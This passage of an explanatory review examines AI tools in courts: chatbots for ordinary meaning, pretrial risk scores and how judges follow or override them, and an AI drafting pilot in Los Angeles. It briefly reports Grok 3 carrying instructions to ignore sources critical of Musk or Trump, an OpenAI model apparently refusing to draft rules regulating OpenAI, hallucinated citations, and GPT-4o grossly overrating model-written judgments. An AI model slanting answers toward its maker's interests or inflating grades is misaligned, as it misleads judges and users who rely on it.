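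An invented example shows how a test could understate the error rate judges encounter if both halves of the hypothesis are true. A court faces 1,000 questions of interpretation, 800 easy and 200 hard. A model gets 5% of the easy ones wrong and 30% of the hard ones. Tested on all 1,000, it makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%. But the judges consult it on only 80 of the easy questions and 120 of the hard ones. On those 200 questions it makes 4 + 36 = 40 mistakes, an error rate of 20%, twice the rate in the test. If the model were equally reliable on easy and hard questions, the two rates would be the same.

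A court could test the first half of the hypothesis by having judges rate how sure they are of an answer before they open any tool, and by logging every query, including those that never lead to a published opinion. If the hypothesis is right, judges will consult the model far more often when their ratings are low. Someone other than the judge should also rate each question's difficulty, because a tired judge may find an easy question hard.

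The second half needs questions with known answers, which hard questions tend to lack. Researchers could use points of law that a higher court later settled, provided the decision came after the model's training data ended. Several lawyers would first answer each question separately, and the questions they disagreed about most would count as hard. The researchers could then compare the model's error rates on the hard and easy questions. They could also check whether rewording the questions changes the model's answers more on the hard ones. If it does, a judge could treat answers that change with the wording as a warning in a case that has no known answer yet.

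### Whose usage does a model reflect?

Newsom believes courts should normally give words their everyday meaning, and he wants to use models mainly because they learn from everyday language. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more than 400 billion words, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, so he expects it to predict how ordinary people use a word. Models can also use context, for instance to tell a baseball bat from the animal, and can interpret phrases that no dictionary defines.

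Newsom also compares chatbots with the alternatives. Surveying the public would be too slow and expensive for most cases. Corpus linguistics, which counts how people use a word in a large collection of texts, depends on the judgement of whoever assembles the collection. Judges who cite dictionaries rarely explain why they picked one definition over another. A chatbot costs little or nothing, and a judge can publish the questions and answers in full. He proposes it only as one aid among several and rejects the idea that a judge should mechanically apply its answer.

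Newsom concedes that models can produce made-up information and may underrepresent people who write little online. One of his own tests suggests that they can also omit regional meanings. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan," it gave only the sled. In parts of the South and Midwest, the word can also mean a knitted cap, and Merriam-Webster lists that sense with a note about the region.

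Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, dispute the main argument. Newsom's account fits the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word from a mass of text. But a model at that stage isn't much use to a judge. Given the question "What is landscaping?", it might continue with "What is hiking?" or with an insult, because both follow such questions online. Its developer therefore trains it further to be helpful and polite, using examples from a small number of researchers and contract workers, and increasingly from other models.

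This second stage deliberately moves the model away from ordinary usage, sometimes noticeably. For example, some users noticed that ChatGPT wrote "delve" far more often than Americans do. Curl and colleagues trace this to Nigerian and Kenyan workers who produced much of the later training data, since the word is common in those countries' formal English.

Companies can also change the answers more directly. Users discovered that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI manager said that an employee had added them without asking and that the company had since removed them. Curl and colleagues also found that an OpenAI model refused to suggest laws that could serve as a template for regulating OpenAI, but answered the same question about Anthropic. They don't report repeating the test, so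 this may have been a chance result, like any other single answer. Even if it was, companies slanting their models' answers would still be a concern, because AI companies go to court too, and a judge couldn't easily detect a slight bias in how a model interprets their contracts.

Newsom thought deliberate manipulation was unlikely. He argued that nobody could quietly add enough text to shift 400 billion words, and that a company wouldn't damage its own product to win one case. His first argument addresses a different threat from the one Curl and colleagues describe. They say that a few dozen examples in the second stage of training can be enough to teach a model to follow instructions and be polite, so whoever controls that stage doesn't need to touch the original text. Newsom's other suggestion, to ask several companies' models, is more useful. It could expose a slant in one of them, but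 not a slant they all share because their makers train them in similar ways.

A better interface can't show a judge why models agree. ChainForge could show that three models agree in a hundred runs each, but not whether they agree because Americans talk that way or because the companies that built them made similar choices. Nielsen and colleagues accept that their tools don't make a questionable use of a model legitimate.

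Defenders of models can reply that private publishers also produce dictionaries, and that judges let clerks do research. Curl and colleagues answer that a judge chooses and supervises a clerk, whereas the company controls the model and can change it at any time. A dictionary gives a general definition and leaves the judge to apply it, but a chatbot will also answer the specific question about the trampoline. This difference mostly disappears if the judge asks only Newsom's general question, but the company still controls the model. A printed dictionary also has the advantage that its editors wrote the definition before the dispute arose.

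Judges disagree about relying on chatbot answers. Curl and colleagues describe *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case in the District of Columbia's highest local court, in which the judges considered whether ChatGPT could show what is common knowledge. The majority rejected it as a reliable guide. A dissenting judge used its answers to support his position, and a third judge was hopeful about AI in courts if courts could address security and privacy concerns.

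The objection is strongest when a judge cites a model's answer as evidence of how people speak. It matters much less if the model only suggests a meaning that the judge then checks in dictionaries or real documents. Curl and colleagues themselves think AI tools can be useful for compiling historical sources.

Researchers could test the stronger claim by asking a representative group of people and several models about the same few hundred words, including regional ones such as "toboggan". If a model's answers closely matched the public's, its makers' choices would matter less for everyday words. The results would apply only to the versions the researchers tested, and the models in *Snell* and *Deleon* are already several generations old.

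## Risk scores: when judges follow them and when they override them

A risk score comes out the same whenever someone enters the same facts, whereas a chatbot may define "landscaping" differently from one day to the next. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts and reports that most of the tools appear to be short formulas built with older statistical methods, not machine learning. Because courts have used these tools for years, and it is fairly easy to find out whether a released defendant came back to court, researchers have been able to study how sitting judges treat the scores. They have hardly done this for summaries, cited recommendations or chatbot answers.

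### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is one of the best-known risk scores in the United States. Dane County in Wisconsin uses it at the first hearing after an arrest. The judge there chooses between a signature bond, which means the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing, and cash bail, which means the defendant must deposit money before going home. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the score reaches the judge:

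1. Court staff look up nine facts about the defendant. Most concern earlier convictions and missed court dates, and age is the only personal characteristic. The formula doesn't use race or gender.
2. The formula gives each fact a weight, based on what happened in past cases, and adds up the points.
3. The points become a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent one.
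4. A second formula combines these with local policy, such as the county's resources and how much risk it will tolerate, and produces a recommendation.
5. The judge receives a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and record.

The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer may mention a job or a family in the area, and the prosecutor may add details of the incident. None of this goes into the formula, so a judge who departs from its recommendation may know something relevant.

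Only the first three steps make predictions. The fourth turns them into a recommendation, so two counties with different policies could give the same defendant the same scores but opposite recommendations.

### Where "high risk" begins

Each score is based on a probability, and someone has to decide which probabilities count as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether the threshold should be 20%, 35% or 45%, and whether it should be lower for violent crimes. They treat this as a value judgement because the data can't determine it.

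In an invented example, a court has 1,000 defendants and a formula that gives each one's exact chance of missing a hearing if released. The chance is 10% for 400 defendants, 25% for 300, 40% for 200 and 60% for 100. If the court released everyone, 255 would miss a hearing.

| Cut-off | "High risk" defendants | Of these, would come to court | "Low risk" defendants | Of these, would miss court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
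| 20% | 600 | 385 | 400 | 40 |
| 35% | 300 | 160 | 700 | 115 |
| 45% | 100 | 40 | 900 | 195 |

A defendant with a 40% chance of missing court is "high risk" if the cut-off is 35% and "low risk" if it is 45%. With a cut-off of 20% or 35%, most of the people in the "high risk" group would have come to court. A judge who sees only the label can't know this or tell a defendant with a 40% risk from one with a 60% risk. The screen could instead show that about 40 in 100 people with this score miss court, and that the county labels any risk above 35% "high".

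Real formulas are much less exact than the invented one. Researchers usually grade them by AUC, the chance that a formula gives a higher score to a defendant who will miss court than to one who won't, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools rank such a pair wrongly roughly three times in ten. Very few studies check whether an outcome predicted at 10% happens about 10% of the time. Without that check, a percentage on the screen could look more reliable than the label without being so.

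### What a recommendation adds to a score

No published experiment seems to have given sitting judges the same score in different formats, such as a percentage for some and a coloured band for others. The closest evidence comes from a policy change in Kentucky. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), bail judges there saw a risk score with no recommendation until June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation, but only if the score was below a cut-off.

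In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. If judges had been lenient in 50 out of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 65 to 70. The defendants posed no less risk than before, and the judges already had a score, so the recommendation itself seems to have caused the increase.

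Albright suggests that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime will probably face criticism, but less of it if the official tool had recommended release. On this account, the recommendation gave judges a new reason to be lenient, and better training in statistics wouldn't remove it, because the judges weren't confused about the risk or too lazy to think about it.

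The study covers only lenient recommendations, so it doesn't show whether harsh ones would have as much effect. But a designer who changes "score: 2" to "score: 2, release recommended" can influence the judge's decision. A court that wants only the prediction can leave the recommendation out.

### Agreeing with a score that the judge hasn't seen

A score's influence is the difference between the decisions judges make with it and those they would make without it. The agreement rate doesn't measure this difference, just as it didn't distinguish Judge B from Judge C. Measuring influence requires a comparison with similar cases that judges decided without the score.

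Dane County created such a group from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated a score for every case, but the judge got the printout only if the case number was even. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups, using first-year results that cover 1,891 cases. The cash bail percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

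| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail overall | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

When the judge had not seen the tool's recommendation, the judge's decision still matched it about 70% of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, because the judge gave a signature bond in 75% of these cases and the tool recommended one in 64%. At those rates, even unrelated decisions and recommendations would match in about 57% of cases.

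Showing judges the PSA score raised their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, though the margin of error puts the true figure between about 2 and 10. In the trial's counts, judges agreed with the score 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 70% when they didn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review mistakenly gives 70% as the rate for judges who saw it. The error doesn't undermine the review's conclusion that the effect was modest, but a reader who sees only the 70% figure might think the score decided most of the cases.

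The judge imposed cash bail more often where the tool recommended it and less often where it didn't. The two changes cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. A court that looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the score had no influence.

Imai and colleagues found some evidence of the same pattern for men and women, though they call it only suggestive. The share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% without the score to 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. If the pattern is real, a formula that ignores gender widened the gap between men and women by giving the judge a reason to be stricter with some men and more lenient with women.

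The 5.6-point rise in agreement is a net figure. If the printout led the judge to agree with it in some cases and to disagree in others, it changed more than 5.6% of decisions. If it never led the judge to disagree, it changed the decision in about 19% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it (5.6 out of 30.1). That share is roughly what Guo and colleagues mean by reliance.

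The trial could also have understated the score's influence. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout, and might have learned from the printouts how the formula treats a missed court date, then applied this in cases without one. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume this didn't happen. To make the assumption more plausible, they used only each defendant's first case, and they cite earlier checks that are consistent with it.

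### Whether the score prevented mistakes

A judge at this hearing can make the mistake of giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or of imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can tell whether cash bail was needless in an individual case, because that depends on what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to get round this. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer of them receive needless cash bail. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in the number of mistakes between the groups, even though they can't count the mistakes in either group.

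Imai and colleagues' preliminary figures show how this works:

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

Mistaken leniency fell by 1.1 points. Correct leniency rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail must have fallen by about the same amount. By this simple calculation, mistakes fell by just under two points in total, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for each defendant's characteristics. They found no significant change in mistakes and describe their estimates as relatively precise. They also found that the judge didn't necessarily override the recommendation in the right cases.

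They also found that if the court had followed the tool every time, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. This is partly because of where the county set the tool's cut-off. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of the 1,891 cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool with a stricter cut-off will usually produce more needless cash bail, however well it ranks people by risk.

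Whether the judge or the tool did better therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. When they looked at new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. For someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad, the overall data don't show which did better. The tool alone was never clearly preferable.

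The researchers also calculated when the court should show judges the score. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants who had the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime. That rule would have reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### The full trial and why outcomes didn't change

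Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their data as interim. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirms that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. The statistical papers call the decision-makers judges, but they were court commissioners, judicial officers who run first hearings. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner couldn't. Small amounts of cash bail accounted for most of the difference.

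But 28% of defendants in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crimes, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations but aren't certain of either.

The score didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail also made little difference to what people did. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, a small cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way on either.

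If that estimate is right, even a very good score could hardly have changed the outcomes. Going by the first-year figures, the score changes the decision for about 56 in 1,000 defendants. If 5% of them respond to bail, the score can affect the behaviour of about three people, too few for a trial of this size to detect. The weakness of the score is a better explanation for why the commissioners made no fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a mistake by what the person would do on a signature bond, so mistakes could have fallen even if bail deterred nobody.

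The county started printing the score for every eligible defendant in custody in January 2020, four years before the final report, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The change ended the comparison group that would have shown whether the commissioners came to rely on the score more over time.

### Judges who override well, and the many who don't

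A judge who can override a risk score improves on it only by overriding it in the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this with bail decisions in an American city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 people, 20 of whom would be arrested again, and a judge overrides it to detain ten of them. If she chose the ten at random, about two would be people who would have been arrested again. Her knowledge of the cases is useful only if it helps her pick out more than two. For most of the judges in the study, private knowledge and experience apparently did not improve their choices beyond chance.

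The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, describing the same study, report that the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. They add that the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict whether they would misbehave.

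The study covered 62 judges, so the successful 10% is about six people, and it would be risky to build a training course around the habits of so few. The result is still evidence against both forbidding overrides, which would lose what the better judges know, and encouraging every judge to override more, which would probably add mistakes.

These findings seem to clash with those from Dane County, where following the tool every time would have caused more needless cash bail, but the two studies covered different places, tools and questions. Angelova and colleagues looked at the cases in which a judge overrode the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a whole set of decisions with a recommendation that used a strict cut-off. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than most judges do and still give poor advice because the county set the cut-off at the wrong level.

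A court could ask judges to record the reason for each override. If a judge wrote "out-of-state address", the court could then easily check what happened to similar defendants whom other judges released. Few courts seem to be set up for this. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) tested how well the PSA predicts there and recommended clarifying the procedures for overrides and monitoring how they affect decisions. The court would need to review many overrides together, because a reasonable override can still turn out badly.

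### When a judge departs from the score on purpose

At bail hearings, judges are legally required mainly to assess risk. Sentencing has other purposes too, such as punishing people as much as they deserve, so a judge may believe a risk score and still not follow it. Virginia gives judges a score when they sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies, to help identify those who could safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but also systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggested they had aims besides reducing risk.

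The clearest example of judges overriding risk scores involves young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores. According to The Washington Informer's report on the study, judges still often kept them out of prison, probably because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. In a table of correct and incorrect predictions, each of these decisions would look like under-reliance on the score, even if the judge understood the score and thought the defendant deserved another chance.

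Some systematic departures are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the same study, race also predicted when judges departed from the recommendation, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. They suggest that bias against members of another group may be the reason. If a court logged only how often judges overrode the score, it could not use that log to distinguish leniency toward a teenager from a harsher sentence for a Black defendant.

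An earlier version of the study reported that the score lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores, but that judges appeared to use it less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that the change in sentences reduced reoffending. The published version likewise found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a tentative simulation from the study, which suggested that fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended if judges had always followed the recommendations.

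The decline in use matters for courts planning a short pilot, because a trial that ended after the first few months in Virginia would have overstated the score's lasting effect. The Virginia judges seem to have relied on the score less as they got used to it, whereas the usual worry is that people come to trust a tool more and check it less. The study doesn't establish whether the judges had found the score unhelpful or had returned to old habits.

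### How much automation bias the evidence shows

The first studies to test the fear that people would simply follow a risk score used lay participants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two laboratory experiments from 2019. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, people changed their prediction about a defendant in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In Green and Chen's, people who saw the algorithm's advice predicted better than those who didn't, but still did much worse than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high. Neither experiment could show much about judges, who know the law and have to answer for their decisions.

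The field evidence is similar. In Dane County, the judge rejected the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases with a printout, and in nearly half of those where the recommendation was cash bail. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied often overrode the algorithm, mostly with bad results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much.

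That conclusion is reasonable as a general description, but it rests on few tools, nearly all of them American. The review acknowledges that it isn't systematic, so it may have missed relevant studies. It doesn't discuss Albright's results from Kentucky, where a recommendation had a large effect on marginal cases. It also gives little weight to an older review of 22 observational studies, because more than half of them had a serious risk of bias. The older review found that using risk tools was associated with less incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half the defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that ratio would reduce the share to about 39%.

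Even when a score has little influence on average, judges may also rely on it too much in the cases where it changes their decision. In Dane County, the printout moved some decisions towards the recommendation without significantly reducing mistakes. One possible explanation is that it led the judge to replace right decisions with wrong ones, such as unnecessary cash bail, about as often as the reverse. The trial can't confirm this because it didn't record the judge's view before the printout arrived.

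The Kentucky result also suggests that "automation bias" is too broad a term. A judge may follow a recommendation because she has stopped looking at the file, or because following it protects her from blame. More time with the file might help in the first case. In the second, she may already have read every page, and the court would have to change what happens to judges whose reasonable decisions turn out badly.

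### Why a draft ruling may affect judges differently

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left studies of document drafting out of their review, so these findings shouldn't be taken as reassurance about AI tools that write. They focus on risk scores partly because missing court is a clear outcome, while the correctness of a legal opinion is hard to measure. Over-reliance on a bad draft would therefore be harder to detect than over-reliance on a risk score, even if it were more common.

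Rejecting a score takes no extra work. The Dane County judge could read a recommendation of cash bail, disagree and order a signature bond within seconds. A judge who disagrees with a ten-page draft has to rewrite it or send it back, possibly with forty other cases waiting. She therefore has a practical reason to keep the draft, even if she trusts it no more than a score.

A judge can also learn what a score leaves out. The PSA uses nine facts, and a defendant's new job isn't one of them, so a judge who hears about the job knows the score doesn't account for it. But an omission can be as hard to notice in a draft ruling as in a summary. The draft might discuss the job, the family and the arrest sensibly but leave out a witness's correction of her earlier statement. It also includes reasons, which made wrong answers more persuasive in Kim and colleagues' experiment with lay people.

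A written reason does have one advantage over a score of 5, because a judge can check the reason for mistakes. If a draft says that a defendant "has no ties to the area", a judge who remembers seeing the defendant's mother in the courtroom can spot the error. This helps only judges who read the draft closely.

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, the only language model in these studies, for a yes-or-no recommendation on cash bail in the Dane County cases. Llama 3 is an open model that is now several generations old. It did worse than the judge, but the judge never saw its answers, so the test measures the model's accuracy and not its influence on the judge.

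A court could use Dane County's method to measure how drafts influence judges' rulings. Staff would prepare a draft for every case but give it to the judge only when the case number is even. A draft can change which facts the ruling mentions, which argument it rests on and how much money it awards without changing who wins. The court would therefore need people to compare the finished rulings on all of these points without knowing which judges had received a draft.

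## Draft rulings and research memos

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing an AI tool that drafts rulings in February 2026. The tool and the company that makes it are both called Learned Hand, apparently after a famous American judge. In LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026), the company's founder, a former litigator and appeals-court clerk, calls the tool a "reasoning engine" for judges. He told the Californian news outlet CalMatters that every judge and staff attorney should have an AI clerk.

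### From uploaded filings to a first draft

Suppose the insurer in the water-damage case moves for summary judgment because the homeowner reported the leak after 74 days instead of 30. Going by the company's own descriptions and press reports, the work would proceed roughly like this:

1. The judge or a member of staff uploads the motion, the opposition and the exhibits.
2. The software organises the record in a way that suits the type of motion. The Daily Journal, relaying the company's website, lists mapping the issues, structuring the arguments and bringing out disputed facts.
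3. It produces summaries and a research memo on the issues, the evidence and the law. Here, the memo should ask whether the homeowner could reasonably have found the leak sooner.
4. It drafts a tentative ruling and can use samples of the judge's earlier writing to match her style, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.
5. A process that the company calls Deep Verify checks every sentence of the draft against its sources. Links let the judge open those sources.
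6. The judge edits the draft and decides whether to adopt it.

The language models behind all this come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

A research memo can settle much of a case even though, unlike a draft ruling, it doesn't have to name a winner. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments*, an essay written from a judge's point of view, points out that a clerk who writes a memo has already framed the issues, built the chronology and selected the authority. If the memo frames the insurer's motion as "Did the policyholder report within 30 days?", it has effectively decided the motion against the homeowner before the judge reads any cases.

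Drafts that match the style of a judge's earlier rulings need less editing, but they also lack the unfamiliar phrases that may make her slow down when she reads a new clerk's draft.

### The courts that are trying it

| Court | Who uses it, and for what | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | About half a dozen civil judges, to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings | Roughly $314,000, running into early 2027 |
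| Riverside County | Mainly civil and probate attorneys, to draft research memos for judges | $10,000 test |
| Michigan Supreme Court | Review of applications for permission to appeal, civil and criminal | In use since summer 2025, after a pilot |

The company also claims trial courts in ten states as users.

Accounts of the Los Angeles pilot differ on whether the drafts affect real cases. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, which suggests live use. But in May 2026 a court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tests use motions the court has already decided and are kept separate from live cases. The spokesperson also said the court was months, if not years, from putting such a tool into use. The contract allows tests on live cases.

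The contract also covers motions to suppress evidence in criminal trials and requests for relief after a conviction, although the criminal courts were not using the tool when the press reported on it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, sees a use for AI in summary-judgment motions, where lawyers repeatedly cite the same cases. But he called AI-generated rulings "problematic", partly because a judge who sees a proposed answer first may be drawn towards it.

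At a lunch in March, two senior judges suggested that the tool could one day draft tentative decisions in a more sensitive kind of case, petitions under California's Racial Justice Act. The Act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. A colleague who attended called the idea "outrageous". The founder and the court's executive officer denied any plan to do it, though the court confirmed that the contract would permit it. A public defender who specialises in these petitions told CalMatters that they often depend on words with racial undertones. A summary that paraphrases a prosecutor's remark could therefore remove the evidence.

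### No published results

Nobody appears to have published figures on Learned Hand's accuracy, the time it saves or how much judges change its drafts. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of May 2026 it had not released the results. Learned Hand (2025) reports that pilot users in Michigan compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases. Officials in Los Angeles would not describe in detail how they will decide whether the tool is safe enough for criminal and family cases.

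If an hour of a research attorney's time costs the court $100 (an invented figure), the tool would have to save about 3,140 hours to cover its $314,000 price. That is about 520 hours for each of the six judges, or 13 full working weeks, in a pilot lasting about a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because the contract also pays for tests in other divisions and a wider rollout should cost less per judge. Still, a court that wants to justify the tool by time saved should be measuring hours now.

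Old motions are convenient for testing accuracy because the court can compare the draft with the judge's actual ruling. Agreement on who should win doesn't show that the draft is sound, since the original ruling might be wrong or the draft might reach the right result for bad reasons.

An edit rate, the share of a draft's words that the judge changes, is also hard to interpret. Few edits could mean that the draft was good or that the judge barely read it. The rate also doesn't measure how important an edit is, since adding the word "not" to a 2,000-word ruling changes only 0.05% of the text but could change the outcome.

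The court could learn more by planting errors, such as an invented case or a misquoted contract, in some of the drafts while they aren't yet being used in live cases, and counting how many the judges catch. If six judges each read 20 such drafts and caught 80% of the errors, the usual margin of error would be about seven points either way. The true margin would be wider, since one careless judge would affect 20 results. Even with a rough figure, the court could see whether "review and edit" works as a safeguard.

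### How an invented case gets into a signed order

A fabricated authority can reach a ruling through the court's staff or through the parties. In the faulty 2025 rulings in New Jersey and Mississippi, the errors came through court staff, after a clerk and an intern used AI. The judges withdrew the rulings, and the US Senate later investigated both judges' use of AI.

Several people may work on a ruling before the judge signs it, and each may assume that someone else has checked the citations. Suppose three readers would each catch 80% of invented cases if they checked. If all three check independently, they miss 0.8% of invented cases (0.2³), but if two of them rely on the first, they miss 20%. A rule that the judge must review each draft doesn't prevent this unless it also specifies who opens the cited cases.

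The second route begins with a lawyer's brief and is probably the busier one, since lawyers and litigants file far more documents than judges do. Saxena reports that Harry Surden, a law professor, put the number of federal incidents of lawyers filing fabricated citations at 1,000 or more. An example of this route is *Campos v. Munoz*, the California reprimand over the parties' unchecked citations. The San Diego judge Yvonne Campos told a conference that the ruling puts judges on notice that they may face discipline for signing AI-generated work unchecked. Her remark is a summary from a panel discussion, not the appeal court's wording, and a court can criticise a judge's carelessness without making a rule about discipline.

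A drafting tool could make the second route easier. Learned Hand says that all its outputs link to their source in the case file. These links help the judge check facts, such as the date on the plumber's letter. But the case file also includes the parties' briefs. If the insurer's brief cites an invented case and the draft repeats it, the link will take the judge to the citation in the brief, which shows only that the lawyer cited the case. The software has to look outside the file to find out whether the case exists.

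### Three checks for every authority

Suppose the draft in the homeowner's case says, "Late notice bars recovery (*Harlow v. Coastal Mutual*)." *Harlow* is invented for this example. The sentence could be wrong in three ways.

| Check | How the draft could fail it | What software can do | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | No court ever decided *Harlow* | Look up the name and citation in a legal database | Resolve the few that the database doesn't contain |
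| It supports the claim | *Harlow* says: "We do not accept that late notice bars recovery" | Match quotations exactly; flag doubtful paraphrases | Read the passage in context |
| Nothing contrary is missing | A higher court later held that the 30 days run only from discovery of the damage | Search for later rulings and for cases neither side cited | Judge which results matter, and whether the search was wide enough |

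Software can do nearly all of the first check, which is whether each cited case exists. It should compare the case name as well as the volume and page, because an invented case may have a real case's citation. A very recent decision may be missing from the database, so the screen should show "not found" and let the judge decide whether the case is fake.

The second check is harder. Campos described a federal appeal, *United States v. Johnson-Ferris*, in which a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. Looking up the case names would not have exposed the invented quotations. Exact matching would, much as the Default Assistant discards quotes that it can't find in the file. But exact matching fails on *Harlow*, because the words "late notice bars recovery" do appear there, in a sentence that rejects them. A language model might not spot the reversal either, so the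 screen should show the full sentence and the ones around it.

Specialised legal products hallucinate too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test of three legal research tools, including products from Westlaw and Lexis, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. If each answer had that chance of containing a false or unsupported statement, independently of the others, a memo built from five answers would have a 61% to 86% chance of containing at least one. The vendors have changed their products since, so these figures don't measure the current versions, but they are a reason to test them.

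No software can complete the third check, because a search that finds no contrary authority doesn't prove that none exists, but software can help. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes the vendor's marketing claims that a Westlaw tool will show judges relevant authority that neither party cited and problems with the quotations in their briefs. Whether or not the tool does this, the idea is sound. A drafting screen could also list the strongest authority against the draft's result, with a sentence on why the draft doesn't follow it. If the list is empty, the screen should show the judge which databases and search terms the software used.

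The third check applies to evidence as well as law, because a draft ruling, like a summary, can leave out the plumber's letter. The company's public descriptions of Deep Verify mainly cover the first two checks.

### Drafts that look sound until someone reads them closely

A ruling can also be badly reasoned, which none of these lookups would reveal. The clearest evidence comes from Poland, where the National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for the chamber take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts.

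In 2025, Karp and colleagues entered three language models for the exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. The researchers didn't see the case beforehand and submitted the models' judgments uncorrected. The models could draw on many earlier rulings, while the human candidates had only their own knowledge. The official examining committee marked the judgments. To pass, a candidate needs 50 points out of 100 and must not make any fundamental error.

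The researchers also gave the judgments to another model, GPT-4o, together with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee: total (of 100) | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Committee: use of legal provisions (of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Committee: language and style (of 10) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o: total (of 100) | 88 | 90 | 85 |
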